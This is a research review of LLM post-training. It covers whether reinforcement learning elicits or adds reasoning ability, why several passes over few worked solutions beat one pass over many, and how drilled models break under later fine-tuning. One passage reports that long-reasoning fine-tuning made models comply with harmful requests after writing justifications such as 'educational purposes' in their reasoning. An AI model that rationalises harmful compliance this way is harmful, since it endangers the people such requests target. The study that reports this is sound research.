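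These findings weaken any claim of better reasoning that relies on Qwen2.5 models and older tests, including most of the evidence for training on one problem. They also cast some doubt on the MATH-500 scores of s1 and LIMO, though both used a larger Qwen2.5 model that Wu and colleagues did not test. LIMO's result on AIME 2025 is less open to this doubt. The comparison between training on one problem and on 1,209 is still valid as a measurement, since the same contamination affected both. But if both kinds of training mostly brought out methods the model had already stored, their equal scores are little evidence of how many problems a model needs to learn a new method.

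### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

One training problem contains very little information, and rewards assigned by coin toss contain none about mathematics. When such training raises a score by 20 or 30 points, the natural explanation is that it elicits abilities the model already had. These results don't show that reinforcement learning on many problems with correct rewards does only that.

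*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for that broader claim by comparing pass@n before and after training. Trained models do better with one attempt, but according to Wang and colleagues' summary, they gradually fall behind their base models as the number of attempts grows. *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) says Yue and colleagues also showed that the base model produces the trained model's lines of reasoning if it gets enough attempts. Researchers call this "distribution sharpening" because training concentrates probability on answers the model could already give.

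An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of 80 problems out of 100 in 5% of attempts and never solves the other 20, so its average accuracy is 4%. A trained model always solves 60 of the 80 and never solves the rest, so the share of problems it solves at least once is 60% for any number of attempts. The base model overtakes it at 28 attempts per problem and approaches 80% after that. Training has made the model's answers far more reliable but less varied, and it no longer solves 20 problems that the base model sometimes solved.

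High pass@n in a base model is still not conclusive, because a correct final answer may come from bad reasoning or luck. Random guessing finds the right answer to an AIME problem in 23% of cases with 256 attempts and in 63% with 1,000. A model that can rule out most of the possible answers will do much better. Correct answers may also come from contamination, since a model may recall an answer in only some attempts.

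Greater reliability can also be a real gain in ability. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step solution right half the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the solution 60% of the time. Both models would almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts, so pass@10,000 would show almost no difference between them. But only the trained model could regularly go on to solve problems that build on those ten steps. With 30 steps, the base model would succeed about once in a billion attempts and the trained model about once in five. Whether this improvement counts as elicitation depends on how many attempts one allows the base model.

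The arithmetic experiment is the strongest reply among those described here, because Wu and colleagues report that correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond the base model's performance ceiling. On MATH-500, they had used pass@16 as a plausible estimate of such a ceiling, but it is a low one because it allows only 16 attempts. The experiment still shows that the reward mattered, since random rewards on the same problems did not have this effect.

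Evidence from a broader range of tasks is mixed. Qwen3 models can answer directly or use a "thinking" mode acquired in post-training. Javadov and colleagues tried to reproduce the benefits of this mode through prompting alone, by having the model call itself repeatedly to split up a question, propose answers and check them. In the larger models, this matched or beat the thinking mode on arithmetic, coding, Bayesian reasoning and learning from rewards. It fell short on tasks involving risk-taking and decisions under uncertainty.

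That shortfall might mean that post-training had added something new, or that these prompts failed to elicit an existing ability. The successes are also ambiguous, because the version used for the mathematics and coding tests had additional tools, and the direct-answer mode belongs to a model that had already been post-trained, so it isn't a true base model.

A better test would use problems written after pretraining, with answers too long to guess and an independent check of the reasoning. Researchers would give the base model far more attempts than it gets during training, and try good prompts and training with random rewards. If any of these produced valid solutions to problems the trained model can solve, elicitation would be the better explanation. If all of them failed but training with correct rewards made the model solve the problems regularly, that training would have created an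 ability, at least in the practical sense Li and Liu define.

Training could do this even though GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces. Practice on short problems may make their steps reliable enough for the model to solve some longer ones, and GRPO can then reinforce those solutions. Training on a single problem that the model already solves in a fifth of its attempts leaves little room for this progression.

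## 2026: more passes over fewer worked solutions beat more solutions

The s1 and LIMO experiments combined small datasets with repeated passes. Kopiczko and colleagues separated the effects of the two in a paper published in February 2026 and revised in August. They kept the number of updates fixed, so more passes meant fewer distinct examples. Their models did better with more passes, even as validation loss rose. Two earlier teams had also seen fine-tuned models improve while overfitting.

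### Earlier cases of useful overfitting

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early assistant model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 with 16 passes over example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Validation loss began to rise after the first pass, but further passes still improved both the ratings that people gave the answers and the scores from a reward model, a second network trained to predict such ratings. The researchers therefore used the reward model's score to choose the final version.

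In this project, repetition helped the model that writes answers but harmed the reward model, which scores them. The reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of answers, and each answer appeared in several pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) deliberately overfitted several pretrained models by training them for 20 passes over 2,000 short passages of fiction, until the training loss was close to zero. They then had each model continue a text by always choosing the most probable next token. This method, called greedy decoding, usually makes language models repeat themselves.

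People compared the continuations with the original texts. The share of 224-token continuations they rated at least as good as the original rose from 4.9% to 34.3% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and from 25.6% to 42.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Meanwhile, Llama's perplexity on the opening passages rose from 36 to 389. The ratings hardly changed when the researchers blocked the models from continuing any five-token sequence found in their training text, so the models were not reciting that text.

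Overfitting made the models much more confident. Llama's average probability for its top choice rose from 48% to 74%. Greedy decoding picks the top-ranked token regardless of its lead, so training must also have changed the ranking to produce better text. Carlsson and colleagues hypothesize that training to a low loss teaches a model to rank acceptable tokens first. They distinguish the effect from grokking because it appeared after a few passes and without weight decay.

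One experiment kept training at 5,000 updates while reducing the number of passages. The output stayed fairly varied until only eight passages were left. The experiment measured variety, not human preference, and didn't compare repetition with the same amount of training on fresh text.

### Trading examples for passes

Kopiczko and colleagues made that comparison for long worked solutions. They fine-tuned three base models, Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on solutions from the dataset used to fine-tune Olmo 3, which covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation. They removed examples longer than 10,000 tokens and drew sets of 200 to 51,200 examples, with each set containing all the smaller ones.

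Every update used one example. The researchers did a separate training run for each combination of set size and number of passes, up to 51,200 updates, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. They chose each model's peak learning rate by testing single passes over all 51,200 examples, then used it for all of that model's other runs, which should favour the single pass. The models could write up to 30,000 tokens per answer and had 16 attempts at each AIME problem and four at each GPQA question.

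Olmo3-7B reached an average accuracy of 17.7% on AIME 2024 after one pass over 51,200 examples, and 42.3% after 16 passes over 3,200. The model trained with 16 passes also scored higher on AIME 2025 (39.2% versus 22.3%) and GPQA (34.0% versus 11.5%). Its Pass@16 on AIME 2024 was 80.0%, compared with 46.7% for the model trained with one pass. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests for all three models. Every row represents 51,200 updates.

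| Passes × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 × 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

The scores rise steadily over the first few rows for all three models, and the differences are too large and consistent to be luck, even though each setting had only one training run and AIME is a small test. In the later rows, Olmo3-7B stays level up to 128 passes, while Qwen3-4B loses more than half of its peak score, which it reached at eight passes. More passes also mean fewer examples here, so the decline could come from too much repetition or too little variety.

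### The quality of the solutions

To test whether the effect depended on the data, Kopiczko and colleagues had two Qwen3 teacher models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, solve the same mathematics problems. They trained Olmo3-7B on each teacher's solutions and again averaged the scores on the three tests.

| Updates | Passes × examples | 0.6B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
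| 6,400 | 1 × 6,400 | 2.2% | 10.6% |
| 6,400 | 16 × 400 | 20.6% | 26.1% |
| 25,600 | 1 × 25,600 | 3.8% | 13.3% |
| 25,600 | 16 × 1,600 | 20.8% | 35.5% |

Repetition helped with both teachers. With the stronger one, a model trained for 16 passes over 400 solutions scored almost twice as high as one trained for a single pass over 25,600, even though the single pass made four times as many updates. Liu and colleagues found this kind of small-vs-large gap in small networks.

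More data also helped if the model made enough passes over it. At 16 passes, going from 400 to 1,600 of the stronger teacher's solutions added 9.4 points. With a single pass, four times as many solutions added only 2.7 points. Extra solutions from the weaker teacher added almost nothing at 16 passes, so the value of more examples depends on which teacher wrote them.

The solutions did not have to be right. The researchers split the 8B teacher's solutions by whether the final answer was correct and trained Olmo3-7B on each group, with 6,400 updates per run. After 16 passes, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA. The model trained on correct ones scored 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4%. Chance could easily explain the AIME differences and may explain the GPQA difference too. The wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, which could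 offset the harm from their errors. A long solution with a wrong final answer can also contain many sound steps.

The researchers also tested whether heavy repetition made the model forget what it knew. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the four options instead of having it write an answer. Repeated passes over 200 examples lowered the score less than the same number of updates on fresh examples. This test covers only knowledge immediately after fine-tuning, and *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that models trained on repeated solutions are fragile when training continues.

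### How much of the gain comes from finishing

Some of the single-pass scores are suspiciously low. Olmo3-7B scored 11.5% on GPQA, where random guessing gets 25%. A model can score that far below chance only if it often gives no answer. Kopiczko and colleagues found that models trained for one pass finished an average of 24% of their answers before the length limit across the three tests, compared with about 89% after 32 passes.

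The paper's appendix breaks down the results of Olmo3-7B on GPQA, with 792 answers per model. The overall scores there are 2 to 8 points higher than in the main results.

| Passes × examples | Finished | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 × 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

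Accuracy among finished answers hardly changed. If the single-pass model had finished 98.6% of its answers and still got 43.0% of those right, it would have scored 42.4%, slightly more than the model trained for 16 passes. By this estimate, the entire gain of 26.8 points comes from finishing more answers.

That reading may overstate the effect of finishing, because the single-pass model may have finished mainly the easier questions. The 16-pass model finished nearly all of them, so reaching the same 40% on a harder set could reflect better reasoning. A cautious estimate replaces every unfinished answer with a random guess, which would raise the single-pass model's score to 30.6% and leave 9.5 points of the gain unexplained. A model forced to answer after 30,000 tokens should do at least as well as guessing, so learning to finish probably accounts for between two thirds and all of the gain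 on GPQA.

There is no such breakdown for AIME, where guessing is almost useless. The averages over all three tests suggest that selection matters more there. If the 24% applies to the Olmo3-7B model trained on all 51,200 examples, about seven in ten of its finished answers were correct, compared with fewer than half after 32 passes. The single-pass model seems to have finished mostly when it could solve the problem. Researchers could test this directly by cutting off its reasoning and making it answer, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with budget forcing.

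Every worked solution has an ending, so each model's training included 51,200 endings, and a simple lack of examples of how to end can't explain the failure to finish. The longest training example had 10,000 tokens, while an unfinished answer ran for 30,000. The single-pass model must have gone wrong well before it would have needed to stop.

### More passes and more examples

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage in a larger model with larger batches. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. The solutions were up to about 16,000 tokens long. All three runs below made 640 updates.

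| | 1 pass × 20,000 | 8 passes × 2,500 | 8 passes × 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per update | 32 | 32 | 256 |
| AIME 2024 | 48.0% | 61.7% | 66.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.9% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 46.8% | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 45.4% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.8% | 63.4% | 68.9% |

The first two runs processed the same number of examples, counting repeats, in batches of the same size. The run with eight passes scored higher on every test in the table, by more than 13 points on AIME and GPQA.

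The third run did best, but it processed eight times as many examples as the others because its batches were eight times larger. Ren and colleagues conclude that more varied data still helps. The extra computation and steadier updates could also have contributed, and the lead over the second run is small on most tests. The result agrees with the experiments on the 8B teacher's solutions, where more examples helped once the number of passes was high enough. A developer with little computing time should therefore reduce the number of examples first, not the number of passes, while one with more time can add examples and keep the number of passes the same.

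Ren and colleagues also followed the models through eight passes over the full 20,000 examples. On several tests outside mathematics, scores first fell and then recovered to well above the base model's level. As scores fell early in training, answers grew very long and the models kept trying unproductive approaches. As scores recovered, the answers became shorter. A single pass ended before much of this recovery, which could explain why earlier studies found that fine-tuning on mathematics did not help with other subjects.

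The recovery depended on the model's size. Qwen3-14B improved on a wide range of tests, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse even after eight passes, and its answers stayed long. Ren and colleagues suggest that small models copy the length of the solutions without learning their methods.

The training also made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, which a knowledge test would not detect. They often complied after writing a justification in their reasoning, such as that the answer was for educational purposes. Training on the same problems with the long reasoning removed had a much smaller effect.

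### Tasks where fresh examples win

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) give nearly the opposite advice, recommending adding fresh examples and making about two passes. They work at Baseten, which runs AI models for customers, and studied four customers' tasks in security, leasing, support and documentation.

They first trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama models on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight passes. Validation loss reached its lowest point within about two passes and then rose on every task, by 40 to 120% on the harder ones. They then compared repeated examples with new ones, keeping the total number of examples processed the same. Training on 10,000 different examples gave a lower validation loss than repeating 5,000 in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered it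 in all 18 comparisons, by a further 5.9%.

These comparisons measure validation loss, which was a poor guide to the effect of repetition both here and in the studies of worked solutions. When a language model graded the answers by criteria that the customers had approved, the grades held steady or rose through eight passes. O'Neill and colleagues warn against using validation loss alone to decide when to stop training. They also had a language model grade answers from the models trained on the larger datasets, but on only 50 examples per model, which is too few to show whether fresh examples gave better answers.

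When the researchers varied the learning rate and batch size in one-pass runs, models with lower validation loss generally received better grades. Validation loss therefore seems to be a reasonable way to compare training settings at the same number of passes, but not to choose the number of passes.

The stronger argument against repetition is that the models became worse at following general instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, Qwen3-8B fell from 0.73 after two passes over the support data to 0.34 after eight. Scores fell with more passes in about half of the combinations tested and stayed flat in others, mostly on tasks where the original score was already low. Fine-tuning itself caused much of the loss, since the original 8-billion-parameter models had scored 0.78.

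Ren and colleagues found the reverse on the same test, IFEval, where scores were higher after eight passes than after one. The models' starting points probably explain part of the difference. Ren and colleagues used base models, and their Qwen3-8B scored only 0.55 before fine-tuning, even under a more lenient scoring rule. The Baseten models already followed instructions well, so their scores had further to fall.

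| | Kopiczko and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | O'Neill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | solutions in several subjects, up to 10,000 tokens | mathematics solutions, up to 16,000 tokens | business tasks, no long reasoning |
| Examples per update | 1 | 32 or 256 | chosen for each task, from 8 to 64 |
| Main measure | correct final answers | correct final answers | validation loss, graded answers, IFEval |
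| Best number of passes | 8 to 64 | 8 or more | about 2 |

The three studies conflict less than their recommendations suggest. Each found either that validation loss and task performance can diverge across passes, or that performance keeps improving beyond a few passes. Batch size probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because repetition helped with batches of both 1 and 32. The differences between their tasks may explain more of it. Nobody has applied all the measures to the same runs, so it is unclear whether fresh examples would still do better on the business tasks if those were scored by correct final answers.

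Long reasoning does seem to matter, since repetition can also stop helping when the measure is accuracy. In *MeMo* (2026), models learned from synthetic questions and answers about a set of documents. Most reached their best accuracy after two passes, then stayed level or got slightly worse. In those two passes, they saw much of the wording more than twice, because later questions and answers in the training set were built from earlier ones.

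### Signals for when to stop

Since validation loss can rise while a model improves, developers need another signal for when to stop training. Kopiczko and colleagues propose token accuracy on the training examples. For Olmo3-7B it was 75.7% after one pass, 92.2% after eight, 98.0% after 16 and 100% after 32. Dataset size made little difference. After 16 passes, a model had memorised its examples almost completely whether there were 200 or 3,200. Test scores stopped rising at about the same point.

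The signal is easy to measure and needs no test questions, but it is approximate. Qwen3-4B did best after eight passes, when its token accuracy was 96.1%, and worse after 16, when it was 99.9%. Waiting for complete memorisation would have lowered its score by a few points. The signal also doesn't help in choosing how many examples to use, because models memorise 200 examples as completely as 3,200 but score lower when trained on too few. Memorisation may accompany the improvement without causing it.

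In Ren and colleagues' longer runs, 16 passes did no general harm when the learning rate decayed normally. When they doubled the learning rate and kept it constant, scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics, and answers became longer again. In a similar experiment at Baseten, one model scored 0.15 on IFEval after eight passes at a constant rate, compared with 0.39 when the rate decayed, although validation loss was about the same. Some of the damage attributed to repetition may therefore come from keeping the learning rate too high for too long.

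### Why a single pass falls short

Kopiczko and colleagues present the effect as an open problem. Learning to finish answers accounts for most of the gain on GPQA, but doesn't explain why repeated examples teach this better than fresh ones.

Repetition may help by making the model's predictions sharper, as in hyperfitting. Prediction entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, fell as the number of passes rose. A model that spreads its probability widely will sometimes pick a poor token, and a long answer gives it many chances to do so. Suppose a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance at each token of entering a loop it can't escape. It will complete a 5,000-token solution without looping only 8% of the time. If sharper predictions reduce the risk to 1 in 20,000, that rises to 78%. For a 100-token answer, the same change only raises the rate from 95% to 99.5%.

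This would explain why repetition helps so much with long solutions and so little with short business answers. But the risks in the example are invented, and Kopiczko and colleagues used the same sampling settings for all models of a family. If sharpness explains the gain, a single-pass model should improve a lot at a lower sampling temperature, which concentrates probability on the top tokens. If it doesn't, repetition must also have changed which tokens rank first, as hyperfitting did.

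Kopiczko and colleagues lean towards elicitation as the explanation, meaning that repetition makes the base model confident in its own way of reasoning. The success of training on wrong solutions supports this, as does another result from Ren and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-14B on solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The game requires no advanced mathematics, yet the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. The model must have known the mathematics already and learned from the game how to search, check and backtrack. InternLM2.5-20B, which was weaker at mathematics to begin with, barely improved on AIME after the same training.

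Elicitation doesn't explain why training once on each of 51,200 examples elicits less than training many times on a few hundred of the same kind. The teacher's strength also made a difference of nearly 15 points at 16 passes over 1,600 solutions, so the content of the solutions matters even if the correctness of their final answers doesn't.

The remaining explanation is that one pass leaves the model undertrained. Long solutions are hard to fit, and performance in Ren and colleagues' runs fell early and recovered later, which shows that partly learned reasoning can be worse than none. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) shows how this can happen in a model simple enough to analyse. The model is trained on worked examples of gradient descent on linear regression problems and learns to predict each step from the one before. It then has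 to apply the learned step repeatedly to a new problem, for more steps than the training examples contained.

With M training problems in D dimensions and K steps in each worked example, the amount of supervision is

φ = (M/D) · (K − 1).

For large problems, the model learns the correct procedure when φ is greater than both 1 and D/L, where L is the number of data points in each problem. Below that threshold, a learned step can look nearly right and still fail when repeated. The errors can add up across steps, or each step can magnify earlier errors so that they grow exponentially. When problems have few data points, adding supervision first makes long reasoning worse, then makes it stable. This resembles the fall and recovery in real models, although Takanami and Pehlevan varied the amount of supervision, not the number of passes.

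The single-pass models had as many updates as the others, so undertraining can't simply mean too few updates. With the 8B teacher's solutions, a single pass even did worse than a run a quarter as long. Returning to the same examples must somehow make each update more useful. The layer-growth theory proposes one mechanism for networks that start from random weights, but nobody has tested it on these models.

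More fresh data might eventually close the gap, as it did for some of Charton and Kempe's arithmetic models. The largest training budget in these experiments was 51,200 examples, counting repeats. According to Kopiczko and colleagues, the developers of Olmo 3 fine-tuned their own model on more than two million examples for two passes, about 80 times as much training. Two passes were evidently enough at that scale to produce a working reasoning model. No experiment has shown whether more passes over a smaller part of that data would do better, or at what budget the advantage of repetition disappears.

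## 2025–2026: how models trained on repeated examples fare in later training

Kopiczko and colleagues tested their models right after fine-tuning. Developers often keep training, usually with reinforcement learning, and people who download an open model may fine-tune it again. Two models with the same score after one stage of training can respond very differently to the next.

### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

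Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, asked whether the model that scores best after supervised fine-tuning is also the best after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Qwen3-4B models on worked math solutions, varying the number of examples, their length and the number of passes over them. They then applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) on math problems and measured the models' average accuracy on seven math tests.

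Extra passes usually raised the score after fine-tuning, but often did not raise the score after reinforcement learning. The Mistral model's score after fine-tuning improved for up to four passes, while its score after reinforcement learning levelled off at two. Eight passes took four times as much compute as two, and gave a better score after fine-tuning but a worse one after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised the Qwen3 model's score well above the base model's, but its score after reinforcement learning fell as the number of passes grew.

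On MATH-500, Llama models trained on fewer examples with more passes, a higher learning rate or both led by 8.75 points after fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues report a 1.43-point difference in favour of unrepeated data after reinforcement learning, but don't make clear whether this compares final scores or gains. In a second, clearer comparison, the model trained on varied, unrepeated data was 5 points behind after fine-tuning and 5.94 points ahead after reinforcement learning. Some of these runs also used different learning rates, so repetition may not explain the whole reversal.

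A little repetition still helped. In most experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

Training on the shortest solutions had a similar effect to many passes over the same examples. It raised scores fastest, but the models then gained much less from reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues note that these solutions were closest to what the models already wrote.

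A possible reason is that fine-tuning on repeated or very similar examples makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves GRPO less to reinforce. The researchers' search for better predictors supports this. The table shows how well three measurements taken after fine-tuning predicted the ranking of the models' scores after reinforcement learning, where 1 means a perfect prediction.

| Measurement after fine-tuning | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
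|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

These correlations come from only 16 Llama and 10 Mistral models. Still, models whose validation loss rose sharply tended to gain less from reinforcement learning, which gives validation loss a use that the other studies of repetition missed. It is only useful for comparing models trained on the same kind of data, but Pass@64 also worked across datasets, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

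### Three models with the same amount of training

In those experiments, the later training targeted the same skill as the fine-tuning. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) examined what happens to a model's reasoning when the later training targets something else.

The experiments started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base. This model already solved 94.7% of the test problems, which were 221 of the harder MATH-500 problems with whole-number answers. The training texts were the model's own correct solutions to other problems, so they contained no mathematics that it couldn't already do. Sheikh trained three versions for 140 updates, with 32 solutions per update:

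- The "drilled" model saw 579 solutions to different problems, each 7.7 times on average.
- The "once-trained" model saw 4,480 solutions to different problems, each once.
- The "fresh-solution" model saw the drilled model's 579 problems in the same order and just as often, but with a new correct solution at nearly every visit.

Each version then went through three kinds of further training, starting from the same point each time. The most realistic was one pass over 8,544 everyday instructions with answers written by people, at the same learning rate as before. The two harsher kinds consisted of only 20 updates each, at three times that rate. One used 640 of the same instructions. The other used short programming puzzles with bare answers, which taught the model to answer without reasoning first.

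In the tests below, unless noted, Sheikh inserted the marker that opens the model's reasoning, so the model could not simply skip the reasoning. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

| Model | Before later training | One pass over instructions | Harsh, instructions | Harsh, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
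| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

In the realistic stage, the drilled model lost 9.6 points more than the once-trained model (95% interval 6.9 to 12.4). On 59 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, the drilled model fell from 69.9% to 22.0% after the harsh instruction stage, while the once-trained model kept its score.

The drilled model saw the same texts repeatedly and saw far fewer problems than the once-trained model, so either difference could have caused the damage. The fresh-solution model had as few problems as the drilled model, but its accuracy stayed within a point of the once-trained model's in every stage. The damage must therefore come from repeating the same solution texts rather than from a shortage of problems.

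Reinforcement learning avoids such repetition because the model keeps writing new answers. In a related experiment on an arithmetic game, a model trained with reinforcement learning saw its score fall only from 78.1% to 74.7% in the bare-answer stage. Two models trained repeatedly on 579 of that model's answers each lost about 70 percentage points.

Copies of the drilled model saved after about one and three passes lost at most 2.4 points in the harsh stages, so the damage began somewhere between three and eight passes. The s1 model was trained for five passes and LIMO for 15, and Kopiczko and colleagues got their best scores with 8 to 64.

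The learning rate of the later training had a larger effect than its length. After sixty updates on instructions at the original rate, the model trained on repeated examples lost 13.1 points more than the model that saw each example once. After twenty updates at three times that rate, which is the same amount of training if we multiply rate by updates, it lost 36.2 points more.

Because s1 and LIMO used solutions that the student had not written, Sheikh repeated the comparison with solutions from gpt-oss-120b and got a similar result. All three versions again started at about 95%. The drilled model fell to 33.7% in the harsh instruction stage and 1.1% in the bare-answer stage, while the others stayed above 94%. With 60 updates at the original rate, however, the drilled model's extra loss was 6.9 points, about half as large as with its own solutions.

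### Other runs and models

Sheikh is the sole author of this preprint and did all the repeat experiments. An AI system wrote the code and text under Sheikh's direction. The paper reports that an independent audit recomputed the main results from the raw files.

In two further runs of the whole comparison, with new problems and new random starting points, the drilled model again lost much more than the other two. Its extra loss in the harsh instruction stage varied widely, from 12.6 to 61.1 points across four sets of drilled solutions. In the 60-update stage at the original rate, the extra loss varied less, from 13.1 to 17.8 points over three runs. The intervals for single runs cover only the choice of test problems, so they do not include this variation.

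The effect also appeared in a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters and in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has a different architecture. After the harsh instruction stage, the drilled version of the larger Qwen model scored 50.8% and the once-trained version scored 91.0%. For Nemotron, the scores were 22.3% and 81.4%. Both models were less robust in general. They lost accuracy in one of the harsh stages after only about three passes over the solutions, and the larger Qwen model fell from 96.0% to 48.1% in the instruction stage even without prior reasoning training.

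Sheikh recorded the design and predictions before each experiment. Of the 70 predictions, 50 held, 17 failed at least in part, and 3 could not be judged. Twelve of the failures came from the arithmetic game, which was an exploratory test. The main predictions about the damage and its cause held. Several failed predictions concerned how the damage happens, which remains unclear.

### Suppression and recovery

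A model can lose accuracy because it no longer starts reasoning on its own or because its reasoning has got worse. After the harsh instruction stage, none of the 9-billion-parameter models checked started reasoning on its own, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. The drilled and once-trained models then differed by only 9.7 points. Starting the reasoning for them widened the gap to 35.4 points, because it restored the once-trained model's accuracy but not the drilled model's.

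The drilled model often stopped early even when it had started to reason. After the bare-answer stage, its median response was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for the once-trained model, and 40% of its responses had no final answer in the required box. Sheikh tried adding "Wait" whenever a response was short or had no boxed answer, similar to s1's budget forcing. This recovered 41% of the extra loss after the harsh instruction stage but less than 7% after the bare-answer stage. Under a rule set in advance, these results counted as evidence that the drilled model had lost the ability.

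Results from further training suggested the opposite. Sheikh trained the damaged models on the base model's correct solutions to new problems, again with 32 per update.

| Source of drilled solutions | Harsh stage | Before recovery | After 1 update | After 5 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Instructions | 59.3% | 84.7% | 93.9% |
| Own | Bare answers | 22.5% | 51.0% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Instructions | 33.7% | 76.4% | 93.1% |
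| gpt-oss-120b | Bare answers | 1.1% | 21.6% | 91.5% |

Five updates use only 160 solutions. That seems too few to teach competition mathematics to a model that solves 1% of the problems, but it could be enough to restore an ability the model still had. The same training barely changed the once-trained model's accuracy, so the solutions themselves added little.

A second test used training examples with almost no mathematics. They were the base model's answers to general chat prompts, in which it opened its reasoning, worked through the request, closed the reasoning and then answered. After twenty updates on these examples, the two models drilled on their own solutions rose to 94.0% and 92.3%. Such examples could hardly teach the missing mathematics, so the later training must have suppressed the ability without erasing it. A drilled model still reasons badly, however, if its training stops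 after the fine-tuning.

The training method may have made recovery easier. Sheikh used low-rank adapters, which leave the model's original parameters fixed and train a small number of additional ones. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 32 adds 262,144 parameters to the original 16.8 million. The original parameters therefore still contained the base model's knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of them, so recovery might take more training, and the initial damage might also differ.

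A post on the forum LessWrong, *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, reports a similar recovery. Models that had lost abilities after fine-tuning on another model's outputs regained them after fine-tuning on their own outputs. The post attributes the loss to an unfamiliar style of reasoning. For example, Qwen models trained on Llama's answers stopped using their usual formatting when they solved problems. This explanation can't account for all of Sheikh's results, because the main drilled model had trained on solutions in its own style.

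### Sharpening as an explanation

Test scores before the later training gave no sign that the drilled model was fragile, but its token probabilities did. Sheikh measured how far each model had moved from the base model with

B = average of [log p_base(y_t | y₁ … y_{t−1}) − log p_trained(y_t | y₁ … y_{t−1})],

taken over the tokens of solutions that the base model had written. If training changes nothing, B is 0. For the drilled model it was 0.111, which means that an average token was about 10% less likely than under the base model. For the once-trained and fresh-solution models it was 0.0004.

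Most of the change was sharpening. At positions that contributed 63% of B, the drilled model had the same first choice as the base model but gave it more probability. For example, training might raise the first choice from 80% to 90% and lower a single alternative from 20% to 10%. B would still be positive, at 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) = 0.044, because the alternative lost half its probability. The drilled model likewise gave the alternatives that the base model sampled only about half the probability the base model had given them.

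This did not require complete memorisation. The drilled model's top prediction matched 90.7% of the tokens in its training solutions, compared with 85.1% for the base model. The best models in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments had often memorised more.

To test whether sharpening alone caused the fragility, Sheikh sharpened a fourth model without repetition. It trained once on solutions that the base model had written at a lower sampling temperature, which favours the most likely tokens. Its B reached 0.082, about three quarters of the drilled model's. But its score, which started at 93.1%, was 95.0% after the harsh instruction stage and 92.4% after the bare-answer stage.

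The control doesn't rule out that fragility begins at some level between 0.082 and 0.111, or that the two models became sharper at different points in their reasoning. On the arithmetic game, however, a drilled model with a B of only 0.0085 still lost 27.1 points. Sheikh had kept its B low by mixing the starting model's own answers into the training. A model can therefore be fragile with a low B or robust with a fairly high one.

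The later training also did more than reverse the drilling. After 20 harsh updates on instructions, the drilled model assigned a lower probability to its own earlier solutions than the base model did, whereas undoing the drilling would only have returned it to the base model's level. Sheikh had also predicted that this stage would move the drilled model further from the base model's reasoning, but it moved slightly closer, without regaining its accuracy.

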